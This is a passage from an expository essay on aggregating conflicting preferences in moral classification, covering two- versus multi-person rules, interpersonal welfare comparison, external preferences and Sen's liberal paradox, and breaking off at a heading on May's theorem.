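# From Two People to Many: Aggregating Conflicting Preferences in a Moral Classification

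## Classifying an act by two people's preferences, and what a third person changes

Aggregating preferences means turning what several people want into one verdict about what to do or which outcome is better. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study this problem in social choice theory. The field began in the eighteenth century with two French writers on voting, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it grew rapidly in the twentieth century with the economists Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Moral philosophers face the same problem whenever an act helps some people and harms others. The problem arises with as few as two people, so it is natural to settle that case first and hope that larger groups follow the same pattern.

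A *two-person scheme* is a rule that classifies an act by the preferences of the two people it affects. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and the act is playing music after ten at night. Each of them may be for it, against it or indifferent. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, wrote these three attitudes as 1, −1 and 0. Together, Ana and Ben have nine possible combinations of attitudes. If it does not matter who holds which attitude, "Ana for, Ben against" and "Ana against, Ben for" count as the same type of case, which leaves six types: both for, one for and one indifferent, both indifferent, one against and one indifferent, both against, and one for and one against. A *conflict* is a case in which at least one affected person wants the agent to do the act and at least one wants the agent not to. Only the last of the six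 types is a conflict.

Dropping the names is already a moral decision. Separating generous acts from selfish ones requires knowing whether the person who acts is also the person the act disadvantages. Ana playing music that she wants and Ben does not is then quite different from Ana playing music that Ben wants and she does not, so all nine combinations matter. The shorter list of six suits someone who wants a verdict that is impartial between the two people.

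Suppose Cora moves in. Three people's preferences can combine in 27 ways, which fall into ten types. Three of these types are conflicts: two for and one against, one for and two against, and one for, one against and one indifferent. In general, a group of *n* people has (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 types, and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them are conflicts.

| People affected | Combinations | Types, ignoring names | Types that are conflicts |
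|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 243 | 21 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 66 | 45 |

These figures show that conflict, a single entry in the two-person list, takes up most of the list for a group of ten. They don't estimate how often real groups fall into each type.

### Why agreement is easy and conflict is not

When nobody has an opposing preference, the direction of the preferences is enough to classify the act. The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, covers these cases. In *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, Chapman (2012) gives it roughly as the principle that we should do something good for a person if we can do so without doing ill to another. If Ana wants music and Ben does not mind, playing it satisfies her and does him no harm. We do not need to compare the two, so it does not matter how much Ana wants the music or which of them has had the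 harder week.

Even agreement can mislead, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. They agree for contradictory reasons, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is the better option. The example depends on uncertainty, since the agreement would presumably vanish if both men knew who was going to win.

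But when the two people disagree, a scheme must return a tie if it treats them alike and also treats doing the act and not doing it alike. Suppose Ana is for the act and Ben is against it. If they swap preferences, the verdict must stay the same, because it doesn't matter who holds which preference. The swap also reverses each person's preference, so it must reverse the verdict. Only a tie stays the same when reversed. This is why majority voting between two people ends in a tie whenever they disagree.

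To break the tie, a scheme needs to know more than which option each person prefers. It could treat the options differently, keeping the status quo unless both people want a change. It could take into account which person is worse off. Or it could use *strength*, a number for how much a person prefers one option to the other, positive if they favor the act and negative if they oppose it. If Ana's preference is +2 and Ben's is −5, a scheme that follows the stronger preference decides against the music. Arrow would have objected to the numbers, since he held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. If we accept them for now, this scheme resolves every two-person conflict unless the two strengths are equal in size.

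### Whether two people can stand for many

It is easy to assume that an answer for two people holds for any number, and philosophers who write about moral conflict between persons have sometimes done so openly. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, introduces dilemmas that involve several agents, "of which the two-person case may be taken as typical", and then discusses only two-person cases. His conflicts are between obligations, whereas those in a two-person scheme are between preferences. In his examples, Antigone has a duty to bury her brother and Creon has a duty to prevent the burial, and two parents have each promised a daughter a certain doll when the shop has only one left. McConnell asks whether an adequate moral theory may produce such conflicts at all. The assumption does little harm there, since a single two-person conflict is enough to show that a theory produces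 them. Someone who needs a verdict on a particular act relies on the assumption much more.

There is a formal reason to doubt that a two-person scheme settles cases with three people. Social choice theorists usually define a rule for a fixed set of people, so majority rule for two is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "a different mathematical object" from majority rule for three. Such a rule is a table with one row for each combination of attitudes and a verdict for each row. If each person can be for, against or indifferent, three people produce 27 rows. With three possible verdicts, "do it", "do not" and "tie", there are 3²⁷ possible tables, more than seven trillion. Treating people alike reduces the rows to ten types and the possible tables to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Letting agreement settle the seven types without conflict leaves 3³, or 27, tables. A two-person scheme can settle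 one more type, in which one person is for, one is against and one is indifferent, provided the indifferent person doesn't affect the verdict. The nine remaining tables differ over what to do when two people stand against one, a case the two-person table doesn't cover.

Many of the nine are perverse (in some of them the smaller side always wins). An instruction in words is easier to extend to larger groups than a table is. But with three people, "Follow the stronger preference" has two readings, even though it sounds as though it would work for any number. It may mean following the strongest preference that any one person has, or following the side whose preferences are stronger in total.

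### Example A: the teacher, the students and the bicycle

A small case is enough to distinguish the two readings. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, uses it to examine the philosopher Richard Hare's method of judging an act by taking each affected person's place in turn. In this case, example A, a teacher has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, at the department, without fixing a time. The secretary telephones to say that the students have arrived and are waiting. The weather is beautiful, and the teacher would much rather cycle in than drive. The students dislike waiting and want the teacher there as soon as possible. Rabinowicz gives the teacher's preference for cycling a strength of +4, and the students' preferences against it strengths of −3 and −2.

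One signed number per person is enough because the teacher has only two options. In a choice between cycling and driving, a preference of +4 for cycling is the same as a preference of −4 for driving. With more options, each person would need a separate number for each option.

Three rules could settle the case. The *counting rule* chooses the option that more people prefer. The *adding rule* chooses the option with the larger total strength of preference. The *strongest-claim rule* chooses the option favoured by the person with the single strongest preference or claim. A claim is a moral reason to choose an option for a person's sake, and on many views it is stronger if she is badly off. Example A uses strength of preference alone to measure it. Moral philosophers use other names for the last two rules. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, calls them "aggregation" and "nonaggregation",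 and Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, calls them "Pure Aggregation" and "Anti-Aggregation".

| Case | Strengths | Counting rule | Adding rule | Strongest-claim rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John alone is waiting | +4, −3 | tie (1 to 1) | cycle (+1) | cycle |
| Example A: both are waiting | +4, −3, −2 | drive (2 to 1) | drive (−1) | cycle |
| Both are waiting, neither minds much | +6, −1, −1 | drive (2 to 1) | cycle (+4) | cycle |

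When only John is waiting, the adding rule and the strongest-claim rule agree, as they do in every two-person conflict, because the sum of a positive and a negative number takes the sign of the one larger in magnitude. So a person could apply a two-person scheme without learning which of these two rules she held. The counting rule can't settle any of these conflicts because it always returns a tie.

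The rules give different verdicts once Mary is included. The teacher's +4 outweighs John's preference and Mary's weaker one taken singly, but the two together outweigh it. Rabinowicz observes that opposing preferences cannot "join forces" when a method compares them with the teacher's one at a time. The strongest-claim rule compares them this way, whereas the adding rule combines them. The verdict about the teacher and John does not show which rule is right.

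In the bottom row of the table, the teacher cares more about the ride, and the students barely mind the delay. Now only the counting rule gives "drive". It uses only the signs of the preferences, so it would give the same result if the teacher's +6 were +600. The strongest-claim rule also leaves something out. It does not account for how many people hold a preference, so adding a hundred more students with preferences of −3 would not change its verdict in example A.

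The adding rule can also give a different result from both other rules when those two agree, though this takes at least five people. With three people split two against one, if the strongest preference belongs to someone on the larger side, that side also has the larger total. With five people whose strengths are +5, +1, +1, −4 and −4, the majority and the person with the strongest preference are both for the act, but the total is −1.

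### Two meanings of "pairwise"

Writers on aggregating many people's preferences use the word "pairwise" for two different operations. One is *comparing people in pairs*, where we weigh one person's preference or claim against one other person's. The other is *comparing options in pairs*, where we take two options at a time and judge which is better for the group. Mann uses both senses within a few pages, the first for claims that we compare pairwise and the second for pairwise choices from a larger set of options.

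The first usage comes from a debate about whom to rescue. Chapman traces it to John Taurek, who argued in 1977 that the number of people facing a loss does not make the loss any greater. Taurek thought it natural to compare one person's pain with that of any single member of a group, but unnatural to add up the group's separate pains. Thomas Nagel later named this procedure "pairwise comparison". In example A, it means comparing the teacher with John and then with Mary.

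The second usage comes from voting theory. In pairwise majority voting (Condorcet's method), everyone votes on every pair of options. Example A has one pair, cycling and driving, so it needs one vote. If a bus were also an option, there would be three pairs, and the teacher and both students would vote on each.

Chapman gives an example in which comparing both people and options in pairs leads to a troubling cycle. Tom, Dick and Harriet, in that order, would have welfare of (6, 10, 2) under option C, (1, 10, 9) under D and (8, 4, 3) under E. In each choice between two options, the largest individual stake decides. Between C and D, Harriet would gain 7 from D and Tom would lose 5, so D beats C. Between D and E, Tom would gain 7 from E and the other two would lose 6 each, so E beats D. Between E and C, Dick would gain 6 from C, more than either of the others would lose, so C beats E. Each verdict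 comes from comparing people in pairs, but the cycle appears only when someone also compares the options in pairs.

The hope that two people can stand for many resembles May's view of choices among options. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, records that May expected the choice among many options to reduce to the choice between two, once we know the group's preference on each pair. Arrow replied that this would be correct only if the group's preferences were transitive, so that whenever x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z.

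### Six tests for a larger rule

Six tests, most of them from social choice theory, help to judge how well a rule for three or more people extends a two-person scheme.

1. *Unanimity.* If at least one affected person prefers an option and nobody prefers the alternative, the rule chooses that option.
2. *Two-person verdicts.* If all but two of the affected people are indifferent, the rule gives the verdict that the two-person scheme gives for those two.
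3. *Equal treatment.* If people exchange preferences with one another, the verdict stays the same.
4. *Added supporter.* If an option wins, and one more person joins the group who likes that option best, it still wins.
5. *No cycles.* The rule never has x beating y, y beating z and z beating x.
6. *Independence.* How the rule ranks two options depends only on people's preferences between those two, and never on a third.

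The unanimity test here is the stronger of two versions in use. Arrow's version, the weak Pareto principle, applies only when everybody strictly prefers the same option. It covers two of the ten three-person types, "all for" and "all against", and leaves out the four in which some people are indifferent and the rest agree.

The least standard of the six tests requires a rule for larger groups to keep the scheme's two-person verdicts, and it is the only test that ties the rule to the scheme it extends. If the scheme resolves conflicts by strength of preference, the counting rule fails because it returns a tie where the scheme gives a verdict. The adding rule and the strongest-claim rule both pass.

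Social choice theory has a condition that looks similar, called *population-consistency*. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) defines it as the requirement that whatever two separate groups would both choose, they also choose when they merge. The adding rule satisfies this condition, even though in example A it favors cycling for the teacher and John, and for the teacher and Mary, but driving for all three. Those two pairs share the teacher, so they are not separate groups. Merging them properly would take a second teacher with the same preference, and the strengths would then be +4, +4, −3 and −2, a total of +3 for cycling.

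Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equal treatment, which social choice theorists call anonymity, does not by itself favour the majority. Suppose Al wants a holiday in the Alps, and Bob and Cait want the beach. If Al and Bob exchange preferences, the beach still wins by two to one, so majority rule treats them equally. So does a rule under which the group prefers an option only if every member does, because each person has the same veto. The philosopher Derek Parfit had inferred from "each counts for one" that "more count for more". Muñoz replies that the inference needs a further premise, responsiveness, by which one person's change of mind in favour of an option is enough to break a tie. The strongest-claim rule, unlike the counting and adding rules, is not responsive. If the strengths are +4, −4 and 0, all three rules give a tie. If the indifferent person moves to +1,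 the counting and adding rules favour the act, but the strongest-claim rule still gives a tie.

Chapman uses "anonymity" for a more demanding condition than the equal-treatment test in the list. Suppose Tom, Dick and Harriet would have welfare of (1, 2, 3) under one option and (3, 1, 2) under another. The same three levels occur in both, so Chapman suggests that an impartial observer should find the options equally good. The strongest-claim rule ranks the second higher, because Tom gains 2 under it and the others lose only 1 each. The counting rule ranks the first higher, by two to one. Only the adding rule ranks them equally. The other two rules fail Chapman's condition but pass the equal-treatment test, which concerns who holds which preference, not which levels of welfare occur. The two conditions are easy to confuse, and an argument that relies on Chapman's makes a substantial assumption.

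The added-supporter test is called positive involvement. Holliday (2024), in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*, presents it as one way to make precise a basic assumption of democratic voting, that more support for a candidate should not harm that candidate's chances. All three rules in example A pass the test when there are only two options. With more options, many well-known voting methods fail it, partly because a newcomer who ranks one option first also ranks the rest, which changes the comparisons among them. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that no method based on rankings can combine this test with three other attractive properties: choosing any option that beats every other in a majority vote, never choosing an option that loses to every other, and allowing one extra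 voter to turn any tied option into the sole winner. The proof uses five options. Any three of the four properties can hold together.

The tests for cycles and independence apply only when there are at least three options, so neither can fail in example A while the teacher is choosing between the bicycle and the car. Once the bus is added, independence requires that learning more about how John feels about buses not change whether cycling ranks above driving. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) lists a version of independence, along with anonymity, among the basic properties one might expect of a good rule, but says one might later want to relax some of them. Anyone who works from rankings alone has to relax at least one condition, because Arrow proved that with three or more options, no such rule can satisfy unanimity and independence and also produce a complete and transitive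 group ranking for every possible set of individual rankings, unless one person dictates the result. Rankings leave out the strengths given in example A. A rule that uses them needs a way to find out that the teacher's preference is a 4 and John's is a 3, on a scale that means the same for both.

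## Choosing which preferences to enter and how to measure them

Before choosing a rule for three or more people, someone has to decide what information the rule will use. In example A, the teacher, John and Mary each had one signed number. Recording only who prefers what would have been easier, but it would have ruled out the adding rule and the strongest-claim rule. Someone also has to decide whose preferences to include and what those preferences can be about. For example, the secretary might think that teachers should never keep students waiting, and it isn't obvious that this opinion should count alongside John's wish to stop waiting.

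### Rankings, levels and units

A *ranking* lists a person's options from best to worst. The teacher ranks cycling above driving, and both students rank driving above cycling. The counting rule needs only rankings.

A *level comparison* is a judgment about which of two people is worse off, perhaps under different options. For example, we might compare John, who waits while the teacher cycles, with the teacher, who is stuck in the car on a beautiful day. Leximin needs level comparisons because it ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person and then of the next worst-off. A *unit comparison* is a judgment about whose gain or loss is larger, and by how much. The adding rule needs unit comparisons but not level comparisons.

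The two kinds of comparison are independent. Suppose driving would leave the teacher, John and Mary with welfare of 2, 6 and 7, and cycling would leave them with 6, 3 and 5. Cycling instead of driving would change their welfare by +4, −3 and −2, which are the strengths in example A. Leximin chooses cycling, because the worst-off person then has 3 rather than 2. If both of the teacher's figures were ten higher, the teacher would still gain 4 by cycling, so the adding rule would still choose driving. Leximin would switch to driving, because the worst-off person would now be John, who has 6 with driving and 3 with cycling.

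The adding rule is vulnerable to a different change, in which we multiply one person's numbers and leave the others alone.

| Change of scale | Teacher, John, Mary | Counting rule | Adding rule | Strongest-claim rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4, −3, −2 | drive | drive (−1) | cycle |
| Double the teacher's numbers | +8, −3, −2 | drive | cycle (+3) | cycle |
| Double John's numbers | +4, −6, −2 | drive | drive (−4) | drive |
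| Double everyone's numbers | +8, −6, −4 | drive | drive (−2) | cycle |

Everyone's feelings could be the same in all of these rows, because doubling a person's numbers may only change the unit, like measuring a length in inches instead of centimetres. Doubling everyone's numbers doesn't change the adding rule's verdict. But if we have no reason to think that one unit on the teacher's scale equals one unit on John's, the first two rows describe the situation equally well, and the adding rule gives no usable verdict.

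Measuring each person's preferences more precisely on a private scale does not solve this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds even if we know exactly how each person's own gains compare with one another, as long as we can't compare them with anyone else's. Being able to compare either levels or units of utility between people is enough to escape the theorem.

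Moving from two people to three can require finer measurement. Following the stronger of two preferences requires knowing only which one is stronger. With three people, the adding rule requires knowing how much stronger. For example, strengths of +4, −3 and −2 have the same order of size as +6, −3 and −2, but the first set adds up to −1 and the second to +1. The strongest-claim rule still requires only the order. If a claim also depends on how badly off a person is, the rule requires level comparisons too. Prioritarianism, which adds up welfare but gives extra weight to people who have less of it, is more demanding still, because it requires levels, units and a fixed zero point.

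### The case against comparing people, and the replies

Arrow's doubts about comparing welfare between people came from a tradition in economics that includes Pareto, Lionel Robbins, John Hicks and Paul Samuelson. We can watch the teacher choose the bicycle over the car, but the teacher would make the same choice if we doubled every number on the teacher's scale, so the choice doesn't show how large those numbers are. The same is true of John. If welfare is a feeling, each of them has direct access only to their own, and nobody can compare the two directly. Nothing then seems to make it true that one is larger than the other.

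Arrow later softened his position. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992) notes that he discussed a form of comparison called "extended sympathy" in the second edition of his book, and later acknowledged that work based on comparisons could be useful.

Sen replies that the answer depends on the task. People running an election may be unable to collect more than rankings, but someone judging which outcome is better for a group may be justified in using more information, or may even need it. Classifying acts morally looks much more like the second task.

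Another reply is to measure something more public than feelings. Observers can compare two people's resources, or whether each is well fed and able to get around, more easily than they can compare pleasures. But the measure may diverge from what people want. If cycling and driving leave the teacher equally healthy and equally rich, the +4 disappears.

A third approach keeps preferences but fixes the ends of each person's scale, giving everyone 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, which makes the numbers comparable by construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's objection that the resulting comparisons may have a clear meaning but are arguably not morally attractive. On this scale, a modest person eating cheap food counts as no better off than someone whom only caviar satisfies, once each has what he wants most. A more immediate problem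 for a two-person scheme is that, with only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent has a preference strength of exactly 1 in one direction or the other. The adding rule then gives the same results as the counting rule, and every two-person conflict is a tie. Adding more options avoids this, but then the strength of the teacher's wish to cycle depends on which other options we list.

We could also ask people. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have proposed that voters give each option a grade, as in school, and that the group adopt the median grade. But grades are comparable only if they mean the same thing to everyone, and some people grade more harshly than others. People can also exaggerate. Under the adding rule, John could get his way by reporting −30. Taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate for voters who only want the group's grade to be close to their own, but the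 incentive can return when the group uses the grades to choose between options.

Hammond's reply is the most radical, because he stops treating welfare comparisons as measurements of a hidden quantity. On this view, comparing the welfare of a healthy person and a sick one expresses an ethical preference for people being healthy, and so reflects what society would gain by healing the sick. Whether happiness or personal taste should affect a person's welfare number is then also an ethical question. This answers the sceptic, since nobody needs access to anyone else's mind. It also means we can't settle the inputs first and leave all the ethical judgments to the aggregation rule, because the welfare numbers already depend on such judgments.

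The sceptical argument is more convincing against exact ratios than against rough comparisons. Someone whose two-person scheme follows the stronger preference cannot consistently rely on the argument, because deciding that Ben's −5 outweighs Ana's +2 already compares the strength of two people's preferences. A sceptic would have to leave that conflict unresolved too.

### Parties and bystanders

Suppose a mugger wants a wallet and its owner wants to keep it. The mugger is poor, so let the strengths be +5 and −4. A scheme that follows the stronger preference favours the mugger, which is a reason to doubt that strength is all that matters. Now suppose two passers-by would each mildly prefer that the owner keep the wallet, with a strength of −1. If we enter their preferences, the total falls from +1 to −1 and the adding rule favours the owner. But if the passers-by had been friends of the mugger,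 their preferences would have strengthened the case for the mugging, and it would be strange if the verdict depended on who happened to be walking past.

The passers-by instead have to decide whether to step in, and other onlookers have to decide whether to let them. The owner's right to the wallet can be understood as a claim about these decisions, that passers-by should help the owner keep it and onlookers should support those who help. On this reading, the scheme is supposed to guide bystanders, so it shouldn't take their preferences as inputs. This account explains what people assert when they assert a right, but it can't make bystanders the final authority on right and wrong. In a society where everyone accepted slavery, bystanders would side with the slaveholder, but it would still be right to help someone escape.

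A person is a party rather than a bystander if she has something of her own at stake, whatever her physical distance from the event. A passer-by who is now afraid to walk home after a mugging has such a stake, so her fear belongs on the list even if her opinion of mugging does not. Hammond proposes that when a decision affects only one person, only that person's welfare should count. However, Hammond allows anything of ethical relevance to a person to count as a consequence for her, so we can't use the principle to decide whether her distress at a neighbour's private habits counts. Nor can we use it to decide whether to include foreigners, animals or people not yet born, which is one of the questions Hammond says a theory of social choice has to answer.

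### Preferences about one's own life, about other people and about morality

One person's preference can have several parts. Ben's −5 against Ana's music might consist of −1 for lost sleep, −2 for a wish that Ana would spend her evenings studying, and −2 for a conviction that music after ten is wrong. Together these outweigh Ana's +2 for playing, but the lost sleep alone does not, so whether she may play depends on which parts we enter.

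The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a preference for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities *personal*, and a preference about what other people get *external*. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) repeats Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances (a personal preference) or because he holds black people in contempt (an external one). External preferences can also be kind. Someone who bears no ill will to anyone may still take more pleasure in the success of people like himself.

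Bernard Williams used hostile preferences to argue against adding up everyone's preferences. In his example, an intolerant majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. Suppose that expelling a family of four counts as −100 for each member and +0.1 for each of 5,000 neighbours. The total is +100, so the family should be expelled under the adding rule. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are too fanciful to test a moral theory, since real bigots don't have desires intense enough to outweigh the suffering of their victims. But Chang points out that the desires need not be intense, because for any given strength of feeling, a large enough majority or a small enough minority produces the same result.

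None of the rules in example A fully solves this problem, because the numbers leave out relevant information. Sen described two outcomes in which a poorer person gains at a richer person's expense. In one, the government redistributes some wealth. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. If each person's welfare is the same in both outcomes, any rule that uses only welfare must rank the outcomes equally.

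Writers disagree about how much to exclude. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended a form of the adding rule, at first excluded moral preferences and antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He excluded the antisocial ones because, he argued, goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. He kept altruistic preferences, including a person's greater concern for family and friends, but later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded. Harsanyi also wanted to correct preferences that rest on mistakes, using what the person would want with full information and careful reasoning. This would deal with the two duellists who each overestimated his own chances.

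Ben's conviction that music after ten is wrong raises a different problem. It is an answer to the question the scheme is supposed to settle, so entering it treats a verdict as evidence. The political theorist Brian Barry thought it would be rather eccentric for someone judging social welfare to count Barry's own judgment of social welfare in the assessment. Chang concedes that counting moral opinions isn't contradictory, but a utilitarian who counts them may have to sacrifice some people's interests to satisfy preferences that others hold because of a theory she thinks is false.

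In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) distinguishes the aggregation of moral preferences from *interest aggregation*, which asks what is good overall given what is good for each person, and from the design of *voting rules*, where voters may have any motive. Moral preferences need aggregating if moral facts depend on what a group of idealised advisers would prefer, as some philosophers hold, and if those advisers could still disagree. Moral and interest aggregation need different filters because, on Adler's view, a moral preference counts only if it is impartial, whereas a preference bears on someone's well-being only if it is self-interested.

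Adler also shows that a group of disagreeing advisers can settle little. The advisers' rankings may take any form, and the moral ranking may leave some options unranked. Adler requires equal treatment of the advisers, independence and two versions of the Pareto principle. With more than two options, only the Unanimity Rule satisfies all of these, and it ranks options only where the advisers agree. Under these conditions, entering everyone's moral opinions would give no verdict where those opinions conflict.

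### Sen's liberal paradox

A preference about another person's life can cause trouble even without hatred or an overwhelming majority. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the common complaint that majority rule is illiberal and reaches a result that applies far more widely. In his example, one of two people, Prude or Lewd, reads the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, or nobody does.

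| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

Prude would rather read the book himself than leave Lewd exposed to it. Lewd would enjoy the book but likes the thought of Prude having to read it even more. Suppose that each has one protected choice, so that his own preference settles whether he reads the book or nobody does. Three verdicts follow:

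1. Lewd prefers reading the book to nobody reading it, and the choice is his. "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads".
2. Prude prefers nobody reading the book to reading it himself, and the choice is his. "Nobody reads" beats "Prude reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By unanimity, "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads".

The verdicts form a cycle, so whichever option the two end up with, another beats it. Sen proved more generally that no rule that accepts every possible set of rankings can respect unanimity, give at least two people one protected choice each, and always avoid cycles.

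Condorcet's majority cycles need at least three voters, but Sen's cycle needs only two people and three options, so even a two-person scheme can run into it. The scheme has so far dealt with one act at a time, which amounts to two options, too few for Sen's cycle to arise.

Measuring how strongly each person prefers an outcome doesn't remove the conflict either. Suppose each person gives 10 to his best outcome, 6 to the middle one and 0 to the worst. "Prude reads" then totals 16, "nobody reads" 10 and "Lewd reads" 6. Adding the scores avoids the cycle, but only by choosing "Prude reads", which overrides Prude's wish not to read the book.

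### Ways out, and what they cost

One remedy is to exclude preferences about other people, which the political theorist Robert Goodin called "laundering" preferences. The only preferences left are Prude's not to read the book and Lewd's to read it, so Lewd reads it and there is no cycle. But this outcome violates unanimity, since both would rather that Prude had read it. Anyone who adopts this remedy must hold that Prude and Lewd's agreement carries no weight because it rests on each one's interest in the other's reading.

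Dworkin argued for excluding external preferences because he thought counting them was a form of double counting. A person's chance of getting what he wants would then depend on how much others like or respect him, as well as on what they want for themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that excluding these preferences is undercounting and denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, because it works only if we have already decided that these preferences should not count. Chang instead excludes them because the reason for adding up preferences is equal concern for everyone, and a preference that rests on unequal concern for others conflicts with that.

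Such a filter can easily remove too much. Dworkin wanted to exclude even preferences about one's own life when they depend on moral or political views, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner following this policy would see no benefit in the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would therefore count people's moral views when they shape how those people want to live, and exclude them when they concern how others should live. This distinction seems better, though a wish such as Ben's for a quiet and studious household concerns both his own life and the lives of others.

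A gentler version relies on people to set aside some of their own preferences. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes Sen's idea of a "liberal individual", who asks others to count only those of his preferences that fit with everyone's preferences over their own protected choices. Together, the two protected choices rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads" and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". A liberal Lewd would not ask others to count his preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads", because it conflicts with this order. The unanimity rule then no longer applies to that pair, and Lewd reads the book. One liberal individual is enough here, but the remedy doesn't help a group that has none.

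A different approach, proposed by the philosopher Allan Gibbard and summarised in Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, makes people's rights over outcomes alienable, meaning that they can waive them. If Prude insists on his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least, so Prude has a reason to waive his right. If he does, "Prude reads" comes first, "Lewd reads" second and "nobody reads" last, with no cycle. This respects unanimity, but Prude has to read a book he didn't want to read, and Lewd, who wanted to read it, goes without. Prude gives up his right only because of a preference about Lewd's reading, so the outcome still depends on the meddling that caused the problem. The approach also fails the independence test. If Lewd had no way of getting the book, Prude would keep his right, so the ranking of "nobody reads" and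 "Prude reads" depends on a third option. Chang, who also defends a solution based on alienable rights, accepts that theories of this type violate some standard conditions and argues that those conditions are too strict.

The remaining remedy redefines rights. Sen modelled a right as power over the group's ranking of outcomes. Building on a remark by Robert Nozick, later writers modelled it as freedom to choose among permitted actions. Lewd may read the book and Prude may leave it alone, without either ranking outcomes for the group. This seems closer to how people ordinarily think of a right to read. The economist Michael Farrell made a related objection to Sen's approach. If two outcomes differ only in one person's private affairs, he argued, a liberal would say that society has no choice to make between them. Redefining rights doesn't restore unanimity, since Lewd reads the book and both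 would still prefer that Prude read it instead. Gotoh and colleagues cite work showing that versions of the impossibility return when rights take this form.

Someone also has to decide which actions to permit. Gotoh and colleagues contrast the colour of a person's shirt, which everyone agrees is a private matter, with smoking in a shared space. The smoker claims a right to smoke, the non-smoker claims a right to clean air, and the group has to choose between them. Sen argued that the apparent difference between his approach and the newer one depends on how we answer this kind of question. Ana's music is more like smoking than like the colour of a shirt. Treating rights as limits on action would settle her conflict with Ben only after someone had decided whether flatmates have a right to play music or a right to quiet.

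### Individual sovereignty and the weight of other people's concern

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, works out how much room is left for preferences about others if society protects private choices much more than Sen required. An outcome for society is a list with one entry per person, such as what that person consumes or experiences. People and society both rank lotteries over these lists by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Society respects *individual sovereignty* if, whenever two lotteries differ only in what may happen to one person, it ranks them as that person does. This condition protects every choice of this kind, whereas Sen asked for only one protected pair of options per person.

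The theorem also requires that no one care how the chances in her own life are correlated with the chances in other people's lives. Each person's utility then splits into a *self-regarding* part, about her own outcome, and an *other-regarding* part, about everyone else's. Mori proves that society then satisfies sovereignty if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of the self-regarding parts, with every weight positive. Preferences about other people can affect only the size of the weights.

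Sovereignty covers only choices that affect one person. Surprisingly, combining it with the requirement that society rank its lotteries by expected utility excludes preferences about others from every choice, including those that affect several people. A society that follows the theorem has Lewd read the book whatever the weights are, since Lewd would gain by reading it and Prude would lose by reading it. Sovereignty also applies strictly to risk. A government that makes a passenger wear a seat belt against her will overrides her preference between two lotteries over her own life, even if both agree that injury is bad.

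Mori then uses people's concern for one another to set the weights. People already compare others' welfare when they choose between charities, and those comparisons can serve as data. Mori proposes setting the ratio between two people's weights to the geometric mean of the ratios that all the individuals use. Suppose Ana gives her own welfare eight times the weight of Ben's, Ben gives his own twice the weight of Ana's, and Cora gives Ana's twice the weight of Ben's. The ratios of Ana's weight to Ben's are 8, ½ and 2. Their product is 8, and its cube root is 2, so society gives Ana's welfare twice the weight of Ben's. This also deals with the rescaling problem, because if we double all of Ana's numbers, everyone's weight on her welfare halves to compensate, and the verdict stays the same.

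The proposal assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, and about each person's life as that person sees it. Mori acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. Prude doesn't meet it, since he would rather Lewd went without a book that Lewd wants to read. The assumption behind the first theorem can also fail. A pupil's preference between schools may depend on which classmates end up there, so she can't rank her own outcomes separately from theirs.

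Sovereignty also requires giving up the Pareto principle. Mori reports a result by Eden and Piacquadio (2026), who keep that principle and also divide each person's utility into a self-regarding and an other-regarding part. They assume that society's welfare rises whenever any individual's total utility rises, and find that the other-regarding parts then determine society's ranking almost entirely. This is the opposite of the result under sovereignty, where what people want for others has little influence. Mori suggests that, for those who think concern for others should do more than set weights, the theorem is an argument against accepting such a strong form of sovereignty.

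## Counting how many people prefer each option

Counting how many people prefer each option is the least demanding way to settle a conflict, because it needs only each person's ranking of the options. With two options, it also has a strong formal defence for any number of people, but problems arise when there are three or more options.

### Two options: May's theorem

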